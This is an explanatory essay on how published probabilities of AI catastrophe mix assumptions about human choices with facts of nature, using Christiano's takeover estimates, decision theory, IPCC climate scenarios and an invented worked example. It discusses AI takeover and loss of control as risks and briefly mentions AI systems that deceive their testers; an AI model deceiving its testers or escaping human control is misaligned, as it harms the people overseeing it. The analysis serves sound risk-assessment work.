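# Separating human choices from facts of nature in estimates of AI catastrophe

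## What does a probability of AI catastrophe assume about human choices?

A probability of AI catastrophe is an estimate of the chance that advanced AI systems will cause harm on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers, company employees and forecasters have published many such estimates, often calling them "p(doom)". There are no past cases to calculate from, so each estimate expresses a degree of belief. That belief is partly about what people will decide, including whether to regulate AI, how fast to build it and how much to spend on testing it. It is also about facts that people can only discover, above all how hard it is to make such systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, which researchers call alignment difficulty. A published estimate usually combines the two, and readers often cannot tell how much each contributes.

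Figures that Paul Christiano gave in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 show the trouble this causes. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that made ChatGPT possible. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the directors of the company OpenAI. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains the text of the lectures. He said the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly as possible and in the easiest way. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he did not expect developers to take the very fastest route. He said the risk "remains exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses, but gave no number for that case.

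The coin flip is therefore a conditional estimate. It gives the probability of catastrophe if development proceeds at a headlong pace, with everything else still uncertain. That condition changed as others repeated the remark. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures, put the risk at perhaps 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions", which is a milder assumption, close to business as usual. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) linked the figure to an absence of intervention. Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (2026) opened by suggesting that a coin toss may be the best odds humanity gets. This presents an estimate for the most reckless conduct as the best case, although the article quotes the full condition a few lines later.

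Wilkins also reports a second figure from Christiano, which sounds like an overall estimate that also weighs how likely each human choice is. Christiano reportedly saw a chance of "maybe 20 percent" that within a year misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) will keep people from living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. The thirty-point gap between this figure and the 50% doesn't measure how much risk ordinary caution removes, because the two figures differ in outcome and time span as well as in their assumptions about human conduct. By a takeover Christiano meant that AI systems decide what happens on Earth and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Collateral damage can ruin a great many lives without a takeover. The 20% covers one year, while the sentence about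 the coin flip has no time limit and the lecture around it speaks of the next three years. The "next year or so" that Wilkins attaches to the coin flip does not come from that sentence.

Christiano had given more exact estimates two months earlier, when he joined the board in September. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the overall chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He warned that these figures express subjective beliefs and do not come from a model that yields precise or stable results. He also wrote, without giving a number, that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. This conditional claim is far more alarming than the 15%, but the two are consistent because the 15% already gives some weight to the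 possibilities that superintelligence takes longer than three years to arrive, that alignment methods improve, and that developers slow down.

The cleanest comparison comes from Paul Christiano's November interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano called the danger over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers move at full speed without precautions that would slow them much. Only the developers' conduct differs between the two estimates, so the gap gives some indication of how much that conduct matters, although "significantly more" is vague.

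It is harder to tell whether he had also become more worried since September. He described two recent developments as large updates for him, one of them the performance of AI systems on research tasks in mathematics and computer science. But 4% is already "more like" 10% than 1% when compared by ratio, since 10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%.

### What the word "catastrophe" covers

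Other well-known estimates differ from Christiano's, and from each other, in the outcome and period they cover, apart from any assumptions about human choices. *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023) reported Christiano's estimate for a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave the same range, 10–20%, in December 2024, but for human extinction within thirty years. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade, according to *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026). The article's summary places the danger within "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten.

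| Who and when | Figure | Event | Time span | Human conduct assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 (Christiano) | 4%; 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | All things considered |
| Christiano, November 2026 (Christiano and Wiblin) | About 50% | AI takeover | None given with the figure | Fastest and easiest route |
| Christiano, November 2026 (thezvi) | Nearer 10% than 1% | Loss of control, as thezvi reads it | One year | None stated |
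| Christiano, November 2026 (Wilkins) | "Maybe 20 percent" | Death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | "Overall" |
| Hubinger, September 2026 (L.A. Times) | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | None reported |
| Hinton, December 2024 (La Nouvelle Tribune) | 10–20% | Human extinction | Thirty years | None reported |

Extinction is the narrowest of these events. A takeover need not kill everyone. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he would count it as the end of human self-determination even if nobody died. A forecaster's probability of takeover should therefore be at least as high as their probability of extinction through takeover over the same period. The length of the period matters as much. Christiano's 4% and 15% are the same view applied to one year and three years, with nearly three times as much risk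 in the second and third years together as in the first.

Two forecasters who mean the same event over the same years may still give different probabilities because they make different assumptions about what people will do.

### Acts, states of nature and outcomes

Decision theorists have a standard way to separate choices from facts. The statistician Leonard Savage set it out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), using the example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The three possible acts are to break the egg into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The two possible states are that the egg is good or that it is rotten. An act and a state together determine the outcome, which Savage called the consequence. If the cook breaks the egg straight into the bowl, a good egg makes a six-egg omelette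 and a rotten one ruins the other five. If the cook uses the saucer, there is an omelette either way, but also a saucer to wash.

Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision, and an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. The decision-maker attaches probabilities to the states and values to the outcomes, then prefers the act with the highest expected value. Acts need no probabilities, because the decision-maker chooses among them. For example, a cook deciding whether to break an egg into a saucer does not need to estimate the probability of doing so.

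The egg's freshness is a state of nature, meaning a fact that affects the outcome and that the decision-maker can learn but cannot control. Suppose one decision-maker chose whether all AI developers proceed cautiously or race one another. The difficulty of alignment would then be the state of nature. This example is simplified, since research may change how hard alignment is and no single person decides how an industry behaves, but it is enough to show how the probabilities combine.

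Two rules of probability do the combining. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

The law of total probability then builds the probability of A out of separate cases. If exactly one of the cases B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ must hold, then

P(A) = P(A | B₁) P(B₁) + P(A | B₂) P(B₂) + … + P(A | Bₙ) P(Bₙ).

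Under the law of total probability, the total risk is the average of the risks in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. A forecaster can first average over the states of nature to get a conditional estimate for each choice, then average over the choices to get the overall estimate.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of the real risk. Alignment has a 60% chance of being easy and a 40% chance of being hard. Developers are either cautious or they race, and which they do is independent of how hard alignment turns out to be.

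| | Alignment easy (60%) | Alignment hard (40%) | Conditional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are cautious | 1% | 20% | 8.6% |
| Developers race | 5% | 60% | 27% |

The last column comes from averaging across each row:

- Caution: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 0.6% + 8% = 8.6%
- Racing: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60% = 3% + 24% = 27%

The cells contain percentages because "easy" and "hard" are coarse labels. In Savage's scheme, a full state settles whether each choice leads to catastrophe, but "hard" covers a vast number of full states. Even when developers are cautious, catastrophe occurs in a fifth of those states, measured by probability. Nearly all the danger in the example comes from the hard column. The estimate still treats alignment difficulty as uncertain and weights easy and hard by their probabilities.

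Now let two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, accept every number in the table. Ruth has watched the industry for years and gives caution a 30% chance. Omar expects governments to step in and gives it 70%. Their overall estimates are:

- Ruth: 0.3 × 8.6% + 0.7 × 27% = 21.5%
- Omar: 0.7 × 8.6% + 0.3 × 27% = 14.1%

Ruth's headline figure is 50% higher than Omar's, but they disagree only about politics and business. They agree on every fact of nature and on what would follow from each choice. Someone who saw only the two figures would probably guess, wrongly, that Ruth thinks alignment is harder or AI systems are more dangerous.

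Agreement can mislead in the same way. A third forecaster, Lena, shares Omar's 70% for caution and accepts the four risks inside the table, but she thinks alignment is 65% likely to be hard. Her conditional estimates are about 13% under caution and 41% under racing, and her overall estimate is 21.6%, almost exactly Ruth's. The two would appear to agree in a survey, but Lena is more worried than Ruth about the technology and less worried about the people building it. Evidence that should reassure one of them might therefore do little for the other. For example, news of a binding treaty on safety testing would lower Ruth's estimate a lot, but Lena already expected something like it when she made hers.

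The useful figures for a legislator deciding whether to require caution are 8.6% and 27%. On the assumptions of the example, a rule that turned certain racing into certain caution would lower the risk by 18.4 percentage points, and Ruth and Omar would agree on that number. Neither 21.5% nor 14.1% shows this reduction, because each already includes a guess about what legislators and companies will do. A legislator who relied on one of them would be relying partly on a forecast of their own vote. Climate scientists faced this problem with greenhouse-gas emissions and responded by making separate projections for separate scenarios. Forecasters of AI risk still disagree about whether a single overall number is worth publishing.

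The same arithmetic shows how little Christiano's figures reveal about the value of slowing down. Suppose, purely for illustration, that his coin flip and his September figure of 15% concerned the same event over the same three years, and that his views did not change in between. Write w for the probability that developers take the fastest route, and r for the risk if they do not. The law of total probability then requires

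15% = w × 50% + (1 − w) × r.

Since r cannot fall below zero, w cannot exceed 30%. Below that limit, many pairs of values fit. If w is 10%, r is about 11%, which means developers will very probably hold back somewhat, but a substantial danger remains when they do. If w is 25%, r is about 3%, which means a reckless sprint is a real possibility, and avoiding it removes nearly all the risk. Both cases are compatible with the 50% and 15% figures, but they lead to different advice.

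## How did climate science handle the same problem?

Future warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and on how strongly the climate responds. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, treats these as separate questions. It considers several scenarios for how emissions might change up to 2100 and gives probabilities for the warming under each scenario, but not for the scenarios themselves. In the invented example above, this would mean publishing the 8.6% for caution and the 27% for racing, and leaving out the step where Ruth and Omar disagreed.

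### Emissions and the climate's response

Much of the uncertainty about the climate's response comes from climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Climate sensitivity is a state of nature because it does not depend on who emits the carbon dioxide and governments cannot change it. Researchers can narrow the range of estimates using physical theory, temperature records and evidence about ancient climates. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report estimated climate sensitivity at 3 °C, with a "very likely" range of 2–5 °C.

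"Very likely" has a fixed meaning in IPCC reports. The reports follow a 2010 guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues, which assigns a probability range to each likelihood term.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
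| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale rates confidence from very low to very high. Authors judge it by the quality and amount of the evidence and by how far experts agree. Confidence isn't a probability. A meteorologist with good data can be very confident that the chance of rain tomorrow is 50%, while someone guessing from the colour of the sky might give the same 50% with very low confidence.

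*Climate Change 2021*, the Sixth Assessment's volume on physical science, estimates warming separately for different emissions scenarios. In its low-emissions scenario, carbon dioxide emissions fall to net zero after the middle of the century. The best estimate of warming for 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900, is 1.8 °C, with a very likely range of 1.3–2.4 °C. In the high-emissions scenario, annual carbon dioxide emissions roughly double by 2100, and the best estimate is 3.6 °C, with a very likely range of 2.8–4.6 °C. The spread within each range reflects uncertainty about how the climate will respond, while the difference between the scenarios comes from what people do. The ranges don't overlap, so even a weak climate response to high emissions would probably leave the world warmer than a strong response to low emissions.

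For 2021–2040, the same two scenarios both give 1.5 °C, with a very likely range of 1.2–1.8 °C, because the climate responds slowly and the two paths have had little time to separate. So whether an estimate needs to state its assumptions about what people will do depends on the period it covers as well as its subject.

### The dispute over the scenarios of 2000

The IPCC's refusal to put odds on emissions started an argument that still continues. It began with the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), published in 2000, which contains 40 scenarios grouped under four storylines. The A1 storyline describes a globalised world with rapid economic growth, and in its A1FI variant that world keeps running on fossil fuels. B1 has the same population as A1 but cleaner technology and more equal incomes. A2 and B2 describe worlds with more regional economies. All the scenarios hold one human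 choice fixed by assuming that no policy is adopted to limit climate change, while other choices, such as those behind population growth and technology, vary between scenarios. SRES says explicitly that the scenarios are not forecasts and that accurate prediction of emissions is virtually impossible, because population, economies and technology interact in ways that nobody understands well.

In 2001 the IPCC's Third Assessment Report combined new emissions scenarios with climate models and projected warming of 1.4–5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100. The previous report had put the top of the range at 3.5 °C. Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), attributed much of the increase to the new scenarios, particularly their figures for sulphur dioxide, although improvements in modelling also contributed. Sulphur pollution cools the planet by helping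 to reflect sunlight, and the new scenarios assumed that countries would clean it up, so part of the increase came from a new assumption about human conduct.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected that a range without odds left policymakers to invent their own by guessing what experts privately thought. He made the point in *Nature* in 2001, and Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, described defending it at an IPCC meeting in Marrakech, where almost all the SRES authors supported calling six illustrative scenarios "equally sound". He thought it ridiculous to treat an egalitarian world as no less likely than one driven by personal gain. A minister choosing between spending on climate, housing and health needs to know both how likely a bad outcome is and how bad it would be.

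Schneider often asked his colleagues why they weren't all working to stop the next ten-kilometre asteroid. The answer was that everyone knew the odds, about one in 100 million a year, whereas he thought the chance of nasty events from climate change was at least one in two. The comparison shows why odds matter for setting priorities. It is weaker evidence that experts can estimate the odds for emissions, because the frequency of asteroid impacts is a fact of nature with a geological record, while the future of the coal industry depends on human choices.

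In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakićenović, who both helped write the SRES, argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and observed frequencies, while a society's future happens only once and each stage depends on earlier choices. They thought an expert who assigned a probability to such a future would be covering up ignorance. *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) recounts Schneider's reply that the climate of 2100 will also happen only once, and that nobody can measure it in advance either.

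That reply addresses the point about repetition, but two other differences remain. Van Vuuren and Riahi pointed out in *Probabilistic scenario analysis* (2014) that physical laws that held in the past will hold in 2100, while economies and governments may come to work by different rules. People can also react to a forecast, whereas the atmosphere cannot. A frightening projection may persuade governments to adopt policies that prevent it from coming true. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (2004), Dessai and Hulme judged this kind of behaviour largely unpredictable, although they thought the value of probabilities depended heavily on who would use them and for what.

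The Third Assessment Report gave no probabilities for the full range of warming, a unanimous decision by its lead authors that the IPCC (2007) later explained. They knew of no method for putting odds on a 100-year climate forecast that was accepted by enough experts and documented well enough in research to pass the IPCC's review. They doubted that anyone could give reliable odds on social and economic trends after 2050. They also expected trouble in agreeing on a range for climate sensitivity, and they could not rule out an abrupt response by the climate. The last two reasons concern physics, so the refusal did not rest only on the special status of human choices. Research has since weakened the reason about sensitivity, for which the IPCC now gives a probability range, but has made much less progress in forecasting societies.

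### The ranges offered in reply

Other researchers did the averaging that the IPCC had declined to do. Reilly and colleagues (2001) estimated a 90% range of 1.1–4.5 °C for warming between 1990 and 2100. Wigley and Raper, using different methods, estimated 1.7–4.9 °C.

Wigley and Raper ran a simple climate model for all 109,375 combinations of 35 emissions scenarios, 25 values of climate sensitivity, and five values each for the carbon cycle, the cooling effect of airborne particles, and the mixing of heat into the ocean. The median warming across these runs was about 3.1 °C. The probability of warming above 5.8 °C, the top of the IPCC's range, was 0.6%, and the probability of warming below 1.4 °C, the bottom, was 1.7%. The extremes were unlikely because they required several inputs to be extreme in the same direction.

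Wigley and Raper assumed that nobody would adopt a climate policy, so their figures are conditional, though they are often treated as unconditional. Since SRES gave no probabilities for its scenarios, they also treated all 35 as equally likely, as Schneider had warned users would. Equal weighting favours the storylines for which the modelling teams happened to write more scenarios. SRES had 17 scenarios for A1 and six for A2, so equal weighting made an A1 world at least twice as probable as an A2 world, though nobody had argued that it was. Wigley and Raper acknowledged that the assumption of equal likelihood needed further work.

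Schneider's evidence against equal odds was informal. He asked audiences at his talks whether B1 was more probable than A1FI, and among thousands of people no more than half a dozen thought so. But people who attend climate lectures are not a panel of forecasters. The survey of experts by Ho (2019) is better evidence. The experts disagreed widely about future emissions, but they clearly did not consider the whole range equally likely. This supports Schneider's claim that experts hold views which the scenarios leave out. Their wide disagreement also supports his opponents, who doubted that those views could yield a reliable consensus.

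Part of the disagreement can be resolved by knowing who will use the estimate. *Global-Change Scenarios* (Parson, Burkett and colleagues, 2006), a review for the US government's climate research programme, recommended that scenarios set out the user's own decisions explicitly and treat decisions outside the user's control like any other uncertainty. Officials negotiating an emissions treaty need conditional estimates, which give the warming under each level of effort they might agree to. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall cannot control the treaty or the world's emissions, and so needs something closer to an overall estimate that accounts for the likely range of emissions.

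### Three treatments of a human choice

The IPCC fixes the choice as a scenario, and later researchers extended this method. Van Vuuren and colleagues used probabilities within each SRES storyline but did not assign any to the storylines themselves. They reasoned that economic growth over a century is hard to estimate, but easier once one assumes that globalisation continues. For each storyline, they chose suitable ranges for growth, population, energy use and oil resources, then drew values at random from those ranges for 750 runs of an energy model. Without climate policy, total carbon dioxide emissions over the century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. Van Vuuren and Riahi note that the results for A1, A2 and B2 overlapped strongly. Emissions could therefore be similar across three quite different storylines and still vary widely within one.

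Holding policies fixed also shows how much each one matters. Rogelj and colleagues (2013) calculated the chance of keeping warming below 2 °C under different assumptions about when governments act, how the climate responds, how much energy people use, and which technologies become available. Van Vuuren and Riahi report that delay by governments made the most difference, followed by uncertainty about the climate, energy demand, and technology. The ranking leaves out uncertainty about population and economic growth. Even so, a government could learn from it that, of the things it controlled, delay did the most to lower the chance of staying below 2 °C, which a single overall probability of exceeding 2 °C would not have shown.

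Another version of this approach starts from the available policies. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues recommended testing each policy against many possible futures to find out where it does badly, then working out how probable those futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice. Suppose one strategy is best unless the chance of severe damage exceeds 30%. Someone who puts that chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 20% can then agree on the strategy without agreeing on the probability. Lempert and colleagues accepted that this also involves judgment, since somebody must choose the models, futures and policies to compare.

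Forecasting the choice from past trends yields the overall estimate that Schneider wanted. Raftery and colleagues, in *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely* (2017), began with an identity named after the economist Yoichi Kaya, which splits a country's emissions into factors:

emissions = population × GDP per person × emissions per unit of GDP.

They took population from the UN's probabilistic projections. For the other two factors, they fitted a statistical model to data from 1960 to 2010, estimating each country's trend partly from the data for other countries. They then simulated many possible futures and converted the emissions into warming. The median for 2100 was 3.2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a 90% range of 2.0–4.9 °C. They put the chance of staying below 2 °C at 5% and below 1.5 °C at 1%.

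Raftery and colleagues emphasised that this was not a business-as-usual scenario. The data reflected policies that had reduced emissions before 2010, so the forecast included further progress at roughly the historical pace, but it could not account for a break from that history. A delegate to a climate summit who read the 5% as a limit on what the summit could achieve would make the same mistake as a legislator who relies on a forecast of their own vote.

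The same model can also estimate how the odds depend on what countries do. Liu and Raftery (2021) updated it and again found a 5% chance of staying below 2 °C on current trends. The chance rose to 26% if every country met its pledge under the Paris climate agreement and kept cutting emissions at the same rate after 2030. It fell to 18% if only the United States missed its pledge. People planning for the climate that will probably arrive can use the 5% estimate, while the governments that made the pledges can use the difference between 5% and 26%.

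Investors are usually in the engineer's position. In *Why we need climate scenario probabilities and how to get them*, Rebonato argues that scenarios without probabilities are of little help in valuing assets. One of his two methods starts from the carbon prices that economists recommend and adjusts them for how far governments have followed such advice in the past. The other assumes as little as possible beyond a few essential constraints. Both give a median warming of around 2.7 °C in 2100.

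That figure is far from what Schneider's audiences expected. The IPCC's 2007 report gave a best estimate for A1FI of 4.0 °C above the 1980–1999 average, or roughly 4.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. For B1, which almost none of them thought more likely, the estimate was about 2.3 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. Governments have since adopted climate policies that both scenarios excluded, so the comparison is not a fair test of the audiences' judgment, but it does show how quickly probabilities assigned to human choices can become outdated.

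The most ambitious treatment models the choice as a response to events. Moore and colleagues did this in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (2022), using a simplified model in which policy is one of the outputs. In the model, people's neighbours and the weather they experience influence their opinions about climate policy. Governments respond to those opinions, quickly or slowly depending on their institutions. Clean technology becomes cheaper as more people use it. Policies and individual choices change emissions, and the resulting warming affects opinion.

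Moore and colleagues used observations to rule out some of the model's settings and then simulated 100,000 futures. These fell into five groups, whose average warming by 2100 ranged from 1.8 °C to 3.6 °C above the 1880–1910 average. The largest group, with nearly half of the runs, reached about 2.3 °C. The differences depended most on public perceptions of climate change, the cost and effectiveness of clean technology, and the responsiveness of governments. Because public support, policy and cheaper technology reinforce one another, small changes could also tip the model from weak to strong policy, a shift that extrapolating past trends would miss.

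The share of runs in each group is only as reliable as the model's account of politics, which the data constrain only loosely. The 1.8–3.6 °C range is a spread of group averages, so it cannot be compared directly with the 90% range of Raftery and colleagues. The study is more useful for identifying what could change policy than for estimating how likely policy is to change.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

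Climate scientists can assume an emissions path and estimate its effects fairly precisely because they largely agree on how the climate works. Their models are based on known physics. As Schneider noted, researchers can check a model against past events, such as the cooling after a volcanic eruption. They have also estimated how likely different values of climate sensitivity are by comparing simulated temperature changes since 1856 with the records.

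Nobody has an agreed model of this kind for alignment difficulty. Researchers can test existing AI systems, but they disagree about what the results imply for much more capable ones, and they have no record of past superintelligent systems to check a theory against. Two assessors who accept the same scenario for what developers and governments do may therefore estimate very different risks, as Ruth and Lena did. Stating the scenario removes disagreement about human choices, but the disagreement that remains is larger than in climate science. The Third Assessment Report gave no odds on warming, partly because its lead authors expected trouble agreeing on climate sensitivity, even though they already had a numerical range for it.

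AI also has no single driver comparable to emissions. Decisions about power stations, cars and forests affect the climate mainly through the gases they add to or remove from the air, and scientists can put those gases on a common scale. A climate modeller who knows the emissions path does not need to know which society produced it. The conduct of AI developers includes how quickly they build more capable systems, how thoroughly they test them, how well they protect them from theft and what they allow them to do. There is no common scale for comparing an extra month of testing with an improvement in security. The computing power used for training comes closest, but developers can use the same amount to make a system more capable or to find out whether it is safe.

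The IPCC's calibrated phrases would be easier to apply to AI than its scenarios, because the phrases need only a probability. "High emissions" refers to a table of figures that any modelling team can use, but "developers race" has no such precise definition. Readers of Christiano's 50-50 estimate have to decide for themselves which tests and safeguards a developer in a hurry would skip. An AI assessor who wants to use a condition the way climate scientists use an emissions path has to list the practices the condition holds fixed and name the people who would carry them out.

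## What makes regulation or company conduct a choice, and whose choice is it?

Naming the people who control a factor matters because it can depend entirely on human decisions and still be outside the reader's control. A US senator can vote on a licensing law for AI developers but cannot decide what China's government will require of Chinese developers. A factor is suitable as a condition if someone the estimate addresses can set it in time to affect the outcome and can rely on it to stay set.

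A developer can decide how many of its staff work on safety, how hard to check whether its systems deceive their testers, and whether to release a system that does, but it cannot decide whether its training methods tend to produce such systems.

Whether a new law can take effect in time depends on the period the estimate covers. The EU's AI Act entered into force more than three years after the European Commission proposed it, and two more years passed before the Commission could enforce the rules for the most general models. A legislator who reads Christiano's estimate of 4% within one year can therefore do very little about it by proposing a similar law, though such a law would be a real option if the estimate covered ten years.

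Reliability is the hardest of these requirements to meet. A company may announce that it will stop training any system that fails a safety test, then change its mind when a competitor gets ahead. Today the company controls only the announcement and anything that would make a reversal difficult, such as a contract giving outside inspectors access to its tests. Anyone who bases an estimate on the company stopping is therefore assuming more than its managers can guarantee.

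### Decision nodes and chance nodes

Decision analysts separate choices from uncertainties in influence diagrams, which *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) traces to Howard and Matheson in 1984 and Shachter in 1986. The diagrams consist of shapes joined by arrows. Squares are decision nodes, which *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (2013) defines as actions under the direct control of the decision-maker. Circles or ovals are chance nodes, for events outside that control. Those events include other people's actions as well as natural events such as the weather, so a rival company's decision is a chance node.

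An arrow into a chance node means that its probabilities may depend on whatever the arrow comes from. Only chance nodes have probabilities. As Heckerman and Shachter explain in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (2013), these combine to give the joint probability of all the uncertain variables given the decisions. In the invented example from the first section, with developers' conduct as the decision, the diagram has arrows from conduct and from alignment difficulty to catastrophe, and it represents this equation:

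P(alignment, catastrophe | conduct) = P(alignment) × P(catastrophe | alignment, conduct).

Adding up the cases in which catastrophe occurs gives the two conditional estimates, 8.6% for caution and 27% for racing. The equation has no term for the probability of caution. If the analyst redraws the square for conduct as an oval, someone must supply that probability, such as Ruth's 30% or Omar's 70%, and the result is an overall estimate.

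Adding decision nodes would be a modest change to methods that AI risk researchers already use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two current proposals for quantifying AI risk, one of which uses Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is essentially an influence diagram with only chance nodes. Jackson and colleagues consider it a weakness of such networks that well-calibrated probabilities are hard to get from experts. Decision nodes reduce that problem a little, because nobody has to assign probabilities to the decision.

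Arrows can also run into a decision node, where they show what the decision-maker will know when deciding. Suppose a regulator sees safety test results before deciding whether to license an AI system. It can commit in advance to a rule, such as refusing a licence to any system that fails. The regulator chooses the rule, but the test results are a matter of chance, so a conditional estimate can hold the rule fixed and leave open how many systems will fail.

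RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of how to plan for the distant future, sorts the parts of a decision under four letters, known as XLRM:

- X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which are factors outside the decision-makers' control that may affect whether a strategy succeeds.
- L stands for policy levers, the near-term actions that decision-makers could take.
- R stands for relationships, meaning how the levers and uncertainties lead to outcomes.
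- M stands for measures, the standards for judging which outcomes are better.

RAND applied the scheme to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, imagining an audience such as the delegates to a United Nations environmental summit. The levers included policies to make growth less polluting and near-term milestones for progress. The uncertainties included population growth, the resilience of the environment, and future decision-makers, with their information, values and capabilities. For delegates meeting today, the choices that delegates will make at a summit in 2050 are uncertainties. Today's delegates also can't choose how well their policies will work, and RAND classed the cost and effectiveness of policies as uncertain.

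In an assessment of AI risk, the text of a licensing law would be a lever, and its effect on developers would be an uncertainty. The difference between extinction and takeover, which makes published estimates hard to compare, would come under measures. The relationships are the weak point because AI risk has no agreed model, whereas RAND could write them as equations in a computer simulation.

### The same factor for different readers

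The same factor can be a choice for one reader and an uncertainty for another, because readers control different things. The table shows this for four factors and four readers. "Legislator" means a member of a majority that can pass laws, and the rival is a competitor of the developer in the second column.

| Factor | Legislator | Developer | Insurer | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A licensing law | Choice | Mixed | Chance | Chance |
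| The developer's safety spending | Mixed | Choice | Mixed | Chance |
| A rival's release date | Mixed | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Alignment difficulty | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance |

A cell is marked "mixed" when the actor can influence the outcome but not fully control it. Developers lobby on licensing laws but don't vote on them. A legislature can require a minimum of safety testing, and an insurer can refuse to cover a company that does too little, but the company decides whether to do more than it must. A legislature can delay a rival's release only if the rival operates under its laws. A developer's decisions may affect when its rival releases a system, so marking the rival's release as "chance" for the developer is a simplification.

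A mixed factor is easier to handle when it is split in two. For the legislator, "the developer's safety spending" becomes a legal minimum, which is a choice, and the company's response to it, which is uncertain. The influence diagram then has a square for the minimum, with an arrow to an oval for the spending. An estimate that assumes high safety spending leaves out the company's response, so the legislator may credit the law with money the company would have spent anyway or will never spend.

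In the table, insurers have partial control over safety spending, and citizens have no choices. Like the engineer building a sea wall, both mostly need an overall estimate, which an insurer would use to set a premium. But a citizen deciding whether to campaign for a licensing law also needs the conditional estimates with and without the law, and some idea of how much the campaign would raise the law's chances of passing.

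### Adopting a rule, enforcing it and getting developers to obey it

The licensing law is marked as a choice for the legislator, but the legislator controls only its adoption. Its effect also depends on regulators enforcing it and developers obeying it. Under the EU's AI Act, duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including through penalties, began only in August 2026. The Commission must still decide whether to use those powers.

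Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and policing, were also due to begin in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the duties were due to begin, and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Although these duties have little to do with an AI takeover, the delay shows that a legislature can change the date it set for a rule, so even the lawmakers who passed the Act could not count on its original timetable.

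A company may also obey the rules and still do less than an assessor has in mind. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code of Practice, which commits them to estimate and model the large-scale risks of their most advanced systems using "state of the art" methods. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the Code doesn't define the state of the art, and experts haven't agreed on what it is. Two companies could therefore follow the Code in good faith and do very different amounts of work to find out whether their systems are dangerous.

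The invented example shows that an estimate can depend heavily on which stage a condition describes. Suppose a legislature adopts a rule requiring caution. There is an 80% chance that the regulator enforces it, and if so, a 90% chance that developers are cautious. If the regulator doesn't enforce it, developers behave as they would have without the rule. Ruth puts the chance of caution in that case at 30%, and Omar puts it at 70%. As before, these probabilities don't depend on how hard alignment is.

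| Condition | Ruth's estimate | Omar's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| The legislature adopts the rule | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| The regulator enforces the rule | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Developers obey the rule | 8.6% | 8.6% |

The estimate for enforcement is 0.9 × 8.6% + 0.1 × 27%, or 10.4%. Ruth's estimate for adoption is 80% of that figure plus 20% of her estimate without a rule. Omar's is calculated the same way.

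All the figures below the first row could appear under the heading "risk with regulation". Ruth and Omar agree on the risk if developers obey the rule, but adopting it removes about nine percentage points of risk in Ruth's estimate and only about three in Omar's. Ruth values the rule more because she expects worse conduct without it. Their political disagreement returns when the condition is adoption, which a legislature controls. A legislator deciding how to vote therefore needs the row for adoption. The gap between adoption and obedience, 4.0 points for Ruth and 2.6 for Omar, is the most that better enforcement and stricter penalties could further reduce the risk.

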